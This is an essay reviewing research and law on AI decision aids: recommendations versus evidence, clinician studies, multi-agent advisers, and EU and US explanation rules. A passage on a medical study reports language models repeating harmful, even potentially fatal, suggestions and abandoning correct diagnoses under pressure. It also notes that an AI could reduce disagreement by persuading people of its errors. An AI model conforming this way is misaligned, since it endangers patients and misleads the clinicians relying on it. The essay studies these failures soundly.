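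Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations had a lower threshold for accepting a match (a lower criterion, in signal detection terms) than people who worked alone. The shift was largest when an explanation accompanied the recommendation, and it remained when people could also explore alternatives. People who saw evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as those who worked alone. They took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but recommendations still lowered their threshold.

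Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias", but a lower threshold isn't always worse. People without AI were reluctant to accept a match, so the recommendations may have moved users closer to a balanced standard. The shift would matter most in work such as forensics, where a false match could lead to a false accusation.

### Why the results differ

The house-price experiment favoured evaluative AI because the AI was wrong half the time, so people gained a lot by relying on it less. In the income experiment, the model's Brier score was 0.178, not far from the 0.200 of people working alone, so people had less to gain from its help in any form.

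The number of options probably mattered too. With three prices, evidence against a high price leaves open whether the price is low or medium, so seeing evidence for each is useful. With only two options, evidence against one is evidence for the other. The pros and cons in the income experiment came from SHAP, so participants saw much the same information as in an ordinary feature attribution, but without the prediction it explained.

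The experiments also required different amounts of effort from participants. Le and colleagues displayed evidence by default, while Kornowicz put it behind buttons. Kornowicz also added text after a pretest showed that people did not understand bar charts of evidence well. The text may have made the evidence clearer, but it also gave people more to read.

Researchers also use "evidence" to mean different things. In the house and income experiments, it meant how a model weighed each feature. Sun gave people documents to check a factual claim against, and those who used them were more confident in their decisions. People may be able to find out whether a claim is true by reading a document, but they can't work out what a particular person earns from a bar showing that education counts towards a high income.

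### Whether recommendations fix attention

Two studies of professionals give conflicting evidence on Miller's claim that recommendations make people fixate. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed and the pilots had to choose another. The system favoured Hanover but did not account for the many other planes that would also be heading there.

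Six of the eight pilots who received only recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic. So did four of the eight who saw only hints about possible problems at each airport, three of the eight who received both, and one of the eight who had no AI. Only the difference between the recommendation-only and no-AI groups was statistically significant, but the pattern fits Miller's claim.

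Doctors responded differently to recommendations in an experiment reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). In it, 228 American critical-care physicians received difficult cases and one of three kinds of advice. The table shows how often physicians chose a treatment that an expert panel had rated best, and how often they would have done so if they had always followed the advice.

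| Advice | Chose a best treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | |

Physicians did significantly better with one recommendation than with a list of options to avoid, but no form of advice led to significantly different results from no advice. The recommendation drew some physicians to the suggested treatment even when it was poor. Many others adapted poor advice, for example by keeping the recommended fluids and changing the drugs that raise blood pressure. These adapted plans were often among the best.

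The physicians who did this resemble the trainee anaesthetists who settled on a diagnosis and then tested it. Apparently, people can treat a recommendation as an idea to test, at least if they have enough expertise to improve on it. However, the experiment did not test evaluative AI, because the lists of options came without evidence for and against each treatment. Some physicians were frustrated to get several conflicting options with nothing to help them choose.

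### Letting users contest the evidence

A physician who doubts one finding should be able to see how much depends on it. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose building advisers on computational argumentation, which represents a debate as a network. Each finding, diagnosis and treatment is an argument with an initial weight between 0 and 1. Weighted links show which arguments support or attack others. A formula calculates each argument's final strength from its initial weight and the strengths of the arguments that support or attack it.

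In one example, findings such as fever and a positive PCR test support or attack three diagnoses, which support or attack three treatments. When all the arguments start with equal weight, antivirals and antibiotics both get a strength of 0.40, and a drug that opens the airways gets 0.31.

The physician assessing the lung nodule could use such a network to challenge the claim that it has grown without rejecting the rest of the evidence. She would add the argument "The hospitals used different scanners" as an attack on "The nodule has grown". That claim would lose strength, and so would the diagnosis of cancer and the case for a biopsy. After measuring the blood vessel on both scans, she could attack her own objection and restore the strength of all three. She could also change a weight she disagreed with, or add a diagnosis that the adviser had left out.

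In the house-price model, by contrast, each finding bears directly on the hypotheses and can't undermine another finding. Le and colleagues do allow for a user who discounts a finding as irrelevant, such as a dermatologist who gives no weight to hair in an image of a skin lesion.

Yin and colleagues set out principles that the calculation should satisfy. For example, adding support for an option should never lower its rank, and two options with identical evidence and weights should rank equally. Several existing formulas satisfy these two principles, but it is unclear whether a small change in the weights could reorder the options. The paper reports no test with users. The weights are also harder to check than those in the cancer example, because researchers can count how many cancer patients have an irregular border but have no similar way to determine whether an argument's initial weight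 should be 0.5 or 0.7.

### Time, hidden recommendations and lost accuracy

Examining several options usually takes longer than accepting or rejecting one. Decisions took about 20 seconds longer in the word task and 10 seconds longer in the income task than with a recommendation alone, but there was no difference in the house-price experiment. Miller expects people to dislike the extra work and accepts that they may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations.

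Giving hints before a decision is needed can save some of this time. In another of the pilots' scenarios, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea. Pilots who had seen hints throughout the flight and then received a recommendation decided about 82 seconds faster than those who received only the recommendation, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Many of the pilots who had seen hints already had a suitable airport in mind, and the recommendation confirmed it.

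An adviser can also steer users through which options it highlights, which findings it lists and how strong it makes each one look. In the house-price experiment, each price was equally common in the data, so anyone who added up the weights could work out the AI's prediction. Yin and colleagues' system openly ranks the options. They describe the ranking as the system's preferences, not a final decision, but a hurried physician may treat the top option as a recommendation.

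Even a color can influence how pilots weigh their options. The system marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, although pilots considered it safe. One pilot who saw only the hints said that red "doesn't look so good" and gave more thought to Hanover as a result. Pilots who didn't see the red marking mentioned the wet runway only briefly or not at all.

Withholding a prediction can also influence people's decisions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI that withheld some of its predictions. Clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time when working alone, 50% with inaccurate predictions, and 55% when the AI could withhold them. But when it withheld a prediction, they were more likely to leave patients who needed treatment untreated. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing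 was wrong.

Giving evidence instead of a recommendation is hardest to justify when the AI is much more accurate than the user. Evidence on both sides tends to help when the AI is wrong, and a better AI is wrong less often. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), a language model's arguments for both possible answers did not help people overall, but they did make people more accurate when the model's own guess was wrong.

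The house-price results give a rough idea of how much accuracy people might lose by seeing evidence instead of a recommendation. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right about 90% of the houses, they would get about 74% right with its predictions, even if they never found the right price when the AI was wrong. They would get at most 73% right with evidence about all three prices, even if they found the right price every time they rejected a wrong prediction. A better AI would also produce better evidence, which might close the gap.

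Miller mentions a compromise that could recover some of the lost accuracy. The user explores the evidence and chooses an answer, and the adviser comments only if it strongly disagrees. None of these experiments tested that design.

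## Who contributed what to a joint decision, and who answers for it

When a physician asks an AI adviser for the evidence about one diagnosis, her choice of diagnosis partly determines what she learns. Similarly, when she uses a chatbot, she describes the case and asks a question, the chatbot answers the question as she framed it, and she revises her view or asks something else. An explanation of the chatbot's last answer covers only part of how she and the chatbot reached the decision.

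### Why explaining the output is not enough

Suppose two physicians assess the same lung nodule, and an AI adviser gives both the same risk score and heatmap. One orders a biopsy. The other decides to repeat the scan in three months, because the patient told her about an old infection that could have left a scar. Both physicians received the same explanation of the AI's output, so it can't explain why they decided differently.

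The way a physician frames a question can also change the output. A physician who asks a language model "Is it safe to leave this old scar for three months?" instead of "What could this nodule be?" has already supplied a diagnosis. If the model's answer assumes that diagnosis and lists reasons for waiting, every reason may be true, and a faithful explanation may show how the model used them. But anyone reviewing the decision would also need to know that the diagnosis came from the physician.

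People working with AIs sometimes reach an answer that neither they nor the AIs first proposed. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) held trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI agents. On some questions, a team gave a first answer, saw two AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The first answers were right 42.8% of the time and the final ones 81.7%. The team or at least one of its AIs had started with the right answer in 81.2% of cases, so the teams must occasionally have found a right answer that was not among the initial ones. Explaining either AI's output would not show where that answer came from.

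### How clinicians' views change the advice

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how an AI's advice changes when it receives a clinician's opinion. They ran 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 20 times each on 21 versions of eight language models. The models saw one of three things:

- the case alone
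- the case with an expert's possible diagnoses, including the right one, and suitable next steps
- the case with a list that left out the right diagnosis, and next steps that an inexperienced doctor might propose.

The models had instructions to do their own analysis and not to mimic the clinician. Even so, they listed the right diagnosis more often when given expert input. The share of runs with the right diagnosis rose by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and the gain was significant in all 21 versions. Some of this gain was probably copying, since the right diagnosis was on the expert's list. Misleading input lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was significant in 14 versions. The share fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o but hardly changed for Gemini 3 Pro.

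The models also repeated harmful suggestions. Clinicians had rated 246 of the misleading next steps for how much harm they could cause. The table shows the average share of these steps that a model repeated.

| Possible harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
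| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

A model may propose a harmful step on its own, so the clinician's input did not cause all of this repetition. Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, repeated 39% of the mildly harmful steps at least once, but seeing the harmful suggestions raised its overlap with them by only about half a percentage point per run, compared with 34.2 points for GPT-4o.

This influence makes agreement between a physician and an adviser weaker evidence. Suppose a physician estimates a patient's risk of cancer at 30%. An independent adviser diagnoses cancer in 80% of patients who have it and 20% of those who don't, so a cancer diagnosis from it should raise her estimate to 63%. Suppose instead that she first tells the adviser she suspects cancer, and it agrees with her in half of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed. It then diagnoses cancer in 90% of patients who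 have it and 60% of those who don't. The same diagnosis should now raise her estimate only to 39%, but it looks no different to her.

Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician argue with the models. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis when a model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when the model had chosen the right one.

| Model | Accepted the right correction | Gave up a right diagnosis |
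|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

A good partner would score high in the first column and low in the second. GPT-4o gave way to almost any argument, while the reasoning models resisted both good and bad ones. If we treat the two columns as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, GPT-5's sensitivity was about 1.2 without reasoning and 0.9 with it. The comparison is rough because the columns cover different cases, but it suggests that reasoning made GPT-5 more resistant to arguments without making it better at recognising a good one.

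Developers have since replaced these models with stronger ones, so the percentages may not apply to current advisers. The study also didn't measure whether clinicians who received the altered advice made worse decisions.

### What collaboration adds to advice

An adviser can give good recommendations without knowing what the user is trying to achieve, but partners need to know more about each other. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) cites four commitments that Gary Klein and colleagues consider necessary for people and machines to work as a team: they must agree to work together, be able to predict each other's actions, be able to direct each other, and maintain common ground. Kong and colleagues therefore want people to tell the machine about their intentions and the machine to explain its actions.

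Shared goals matter because people can agree on the facts and still disagree about a decision. Suppose an adviser recommends a biopsy whenever the risk of cancer exceeds 10%, and a physician wants to spare a frail 88-year-old an invasive procedure. If both put the risk at 20%, a heatmap won't resolve the disagreement. The physician needs to know the adviser's threshold, and the adviser needs information about what matters to this patient.

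Jain and Khurana (2026), in *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking*, propose training AI agents for this kind of work. In collaborative causal sensemaking, a person and an AI build, criticise and revise a shared account of what causes what and what they want to achieve. In their example, an assistant called Lev helps a physics teacher whose student keeps misapplying Newton's third law:

1. Lev notices that the student's diagrams are right but her verbal explanations are wrong.
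2. Lev suggests that the problem may be one of language, and the teacher helps test this idea.
3. The teacher stops re-teaching the diagrams and works on vocabulary.
4. Lev proposes exercises that suit the teacher's methods, and she chooses among them.

In model reconciliation, the adviser's explanation changes the user's model. Here, either side may turn out to be wrong. Jain and Khurana sketch the goal of training as maximising

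E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] − λ_W E[d_W] − λ_G E[d_G].

The first term is the expected reward from the task, with γ giving less weight to later rewards. The term d_W measures how much the AI's understanding of the situation differs from the person's, d_G measures how much their goals differ, and the two λs set how much these differences count.

An AI could reduce both differences by adopting the person's mistakes or by persuading the person to adopt its own. Jain and Khurana recognise this danger and want the AI to keep its own hypotheses and challenge a person when the evidence is against them. However, the formula rewards a useful disagreement only through its effect on the task. The proposal is a research agenda, and the paper reports no experiments.

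Gor and colleagues tested parts of the idea by letting teams choose their AI partners and silence them for one type of question. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by silencing AIs than they would have by leaving them active, although they usually did it later than was best in hindsight. When a team's two AIs disagreed, the team's rate of picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. The topics changed between rounds, so learning may not account for all of this improvement.

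Telling an AI about the user's limits can also help. In Lopez and colleagues' study, GPT-5 without reasoning listed the right diagnosis in 75.5% of runs on its own and 65.1% after misleading input from a clinician. Telling it that the clinician was not confident closed this gap without removing the benefit of expert input. This statement could therefore be included by default, which would be useful because clinicians who are wrong often don't know it. However, it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions.

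Questions from the AI to the user are less clearly helpful. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, two clarifying questions increased people's acceptance of faulty recommendations almost as much as their acceptance of sound ones. None of these experiments tested whether building a shared causal account improves decisions.

### A record of one biopsy decision

Reviewers who want to know how a person and an AI reached a decision need a record of what each contributed. The table shows an invented record for the lung nodule.

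| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| First view, before any advice | Probably a scar, with a cancer risk of about 15%. Repeat the scan in three months. |
| Information both had | Today's radiograph and the patient's smoking history |
| Information only the physician had | The patient had tuberculosis as a young man, which is not in his file |
| Information only the adviser had | Last year's scan from another hospital |
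| Question | "What should I do about this nodule?" |
| Advice | Biopsy, with a cancer risk of 45% |
| Explanation shown | The nodule has grown by 3 mm and has an irregular border |
| Physician's check | The hospitals used different scanners, but a nearby blood vessel is the same size on both scans |
| Further exchange | She mentions the tuberculosis, and the adviser lowers the risk to 35% but still recommends a biopsy |
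| Final decision | Biopsy, which the patient agrees to |
| What changed and why | She no longer wants to wait, because the growth is real and an old scar would not normally grow |

The adviser brought up the earlier scan, and the physician brought up the tuberculosis and checked the growth. The advice changed her decision, but she did not simply defer to it. If the growth later proves to be a measurement error, reviewers can see from the record who raised it and why the check missed the error. If the record contained only the risk score and a heatmap, they could not tell whether she had seen the earlier scan, doubted it or ignored it.

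The record should include both the explanation shown and the reason for the change, because they may have little to do with each other. A researcher coded why teams in Gor and colleagues' study revised their answers. The reason was agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of cases, the players' own knowledge in 35.0%, and an AI's explanation in only 4.4%. An explanation may have influenced a team without anyone mentioning it, but a log that stored only the explanations would have missed most of the stated reasons.

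People can also misdescribe why they made a decision, especially if they fear a lawsuit. An opinion the physician records before seeing the advice is harder to adjust afterwards. However, writing it down takes time, and committing to an answer can change how people use advice.

The physician in the example did not tell the adviser her first view. Lopez and colleagues recommend that, with models that tend to conform, the AI list its own diagnoses before the clinician shares hers. The physician could have mentioned the tuberculosis from the start, because the adviser needed that fact about the patient, but her conclusion that the nodule was probably a scar could have biased the answer.

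### Advisers with many steps or several agents

A record is harder to keep when the adviser does more than answer one question. Suppose one agent compares the scans and reports that a nodule has grown, a second searches the guidelines for what to do about growing nodules, and a third recommends a biopsy. All three appear to agree, but the recommendation depends on one measurement. The record should show what each agent received from the others, so that a reviewer can trace the claim of growth back to the scans.

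Agreement between AIs strongly influences people. In the trivia tournaments, teams switched to the right answer 82% of the time when both AIs gave it, but 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed and one was right. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong first answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. The 16 agents ran on fewer than 16 underlying models, so two of them could agree because they shared a model and its mistakes.

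Repeated runs of one model are another hidden step. Lopez and colleagues suggest running a model several times and discarding next steps that appear in half of the runs or fewer. In their simulations, this would have cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, while keeping about 73% of the helpful ones. A physician who sees only the filtered answer can't tell whether a useful suggestion was discarded, so the record should include the discarded suggestions.

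Advisers that learn from their users also need to keep a history. Akata and colleagues point out that a system must record changes in its data and settings if anyone is to find out why it made a decision at a given time. Jain and Khurana propose a running record of what the AI has inferred about its partner, for example that a teacher probably prefers discovery because she rejected three drill exercises. If an adviser has inferred that a physician prefers to wait and now recommends fewer biopsies to her, she and her patients have good reason to want to know.

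Physicians won't read all this for every patient. They need a short account like the one in the table, with the detailed log available if something goes wrong.

### What the law asks for

European and American rules provide for explanations to different people for different purposes. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what a person affected by an automated decision can ask for. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The firm that assessed her said it had given certain data about her equal weight, but according to an Austrian court, the information the firm disclosed suggested that she was creditworthy.

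The CJEU held that the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) entitles people to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, so that they can contest the decision. This requires a faithful process account. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The CJEU added that a counterfactual explanation, telling the woman how far different data would have changed the result, might be sufficient.

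The judgment concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", so it doesn't directly cover a physician who weighs an adviser's score. But a decision can still fall under the rule when a person is involved. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, notes that under the CJEU's earlier SCHUFA judgment, a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it.

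The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk:

- Article 13 requires providers to give deployers (the organisations that use a system) enough information to interpret its output and use it appropriately, including its accuracy and known limitations.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing a system understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output and override it.
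- Article 86 lets people ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, if it significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI's output, so it comes closest to requiring an explanation of a joint decision. But it applies only to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit assessment and employment. Software that reads radiographs normally falls under the rules for medical devices instead, so a patient usually could not invoke Article 86 to ask for an explanation of a decision about a biopsy. The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but these logs need not include the user's initial judgment or reasons.

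In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk duties, which include Articles 13 and 14. According to the National Law Review, they will apply to systems on the list from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The right in Article 86 is separate but depends on the same list, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

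In the United States, explanation can help software avoid regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, interprets four conditions that federal law sets for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's judgement without replacing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on those recommendations.

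The FDA recommends that software meet the last condition by providing a plain-language account of its method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and any missing or unexpected data. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition because the professional has too little time to review this information.

An adviser that reads radiographs is a device, however well it explains itself, because it analyses images. One that works from a radiologist's written report could qualify for the exemption. The guidance doesn't forbid software whose reasoning users can't review, but such software remains subject to FDA oversight as a device.

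| Rule | Who receives the explanation | Meaning of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the CJEU interprets it | Person affected by an automated decision | Process account, possibly contrastive |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisation using the system | General information about the tool |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Person overseeing the system | Whatever that person needs to interpret and override the output |
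| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected by a decision | Account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
| FDA's review condition | Health professional | Reasons about the case, with information about the tool |

The FDA's condition is close to what Fok and Weld call verifiability. But it depends on whether the software is intended to let professionals review its advice, not on whether they do, and experiments with clinicians suggest they often don't. The guidance says only that some developers may need to run usability tests.

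### Whether a well-validated adviser must explain itself

Some researchers think an adviser with a good enough record doesn't need to explain its advice. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the question in medicine and found no consensus. They concluded that the arguments rule out black boxes that decide alone, but not those that advise a clinician.

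The philosopher Alex John London argued influentially for putting accuracy before explanation. Supporters such as Lack and colleagues compare unexplained AI to drugs that doctors prescribe on the strength of trials. Critics reply that a drug's effects carry over from trials to other hospitals more reliably than a model's accuracy does. For example, poor lighting in a Thai hospital made many eye images unusable for a model that had outperformed specialists during its development. Hospitals therefore have good reason to test a model wherever they plan to use it, but a heatmap for each patient would be a poor substitute for such tests.

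Blackman and Veerapen add that requiring explainability can never improve the best achievable accuracy, because it only narrows the choice of models. That is true if developers can find the best model of every kind, but in practice they have limited data, and a simpler model may generalise better. The argument also doesn't apply to explanations added to an existing model, since these leave its predictions unchanged.

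Critics of black-box advisers argue that when an AI contradicts a physician without giving reasons, the physician has nothing to weigh against her own view, yet still has to answer for the result. Defenders reply that the legal test is whether she acted reasonably on all the information she had. Blackman and Veerapen compare AI advice to clinical guidelines, where about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone.

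This comparison has limits. A guideline normally states which patients it applies to, so a physician can see when her patient is an exception. With an unexplained score, she may not know whether the score already reflects the tuberculosis. A list of the model's inputs would show her whether tuberculosis was among them, even without an explanation of how the model weighed them. If she has no relevant information of her own, the model's record on similar patients may be a sufficient defence for following it. If a patient sues, some legal scholars expect that courts would need evidence of how the developer built and tested the system more than the system's explanation of one output.

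Supporters of explanation argue that patients can't freely consent to treatment if nobody can tell them why the AI recommended it. Opponents answer that consent has always required patients to know the risks and benefits, not the mechanism. Patients already agree to treatment when doctors can't say what caused their illness. For the biopsy, the patient needs to know how likely cancer is, what the procedure could do to him, and what might happen if he waits, none of which requires a heatmap. But if the adviser gives only a recommendation, the patient can't see the judgement behind it about how many unnecessary biopsies are worth one early diagnosis. He may see that trade-off differently, so he should hear about it even if the model is extremely accurate.

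Explanation matters most when someone wants to contest a decision. The woman in the Austrian case could not effectively challenge her credit assessment without knowing which data had counted against her. The assessment's overall accuracy would not have helped her, because an accurate system can still be wrong about one person. Blackman and Veerapen argue that in medicine, patients can question the clinician, who can explain the decision even if the AI can't. That works if the clinician has her own reasons, such as growth that she measured. If she followed the AI's score only because of its track record, she can tell the patient how often it is right, but not why it should be right in his case.
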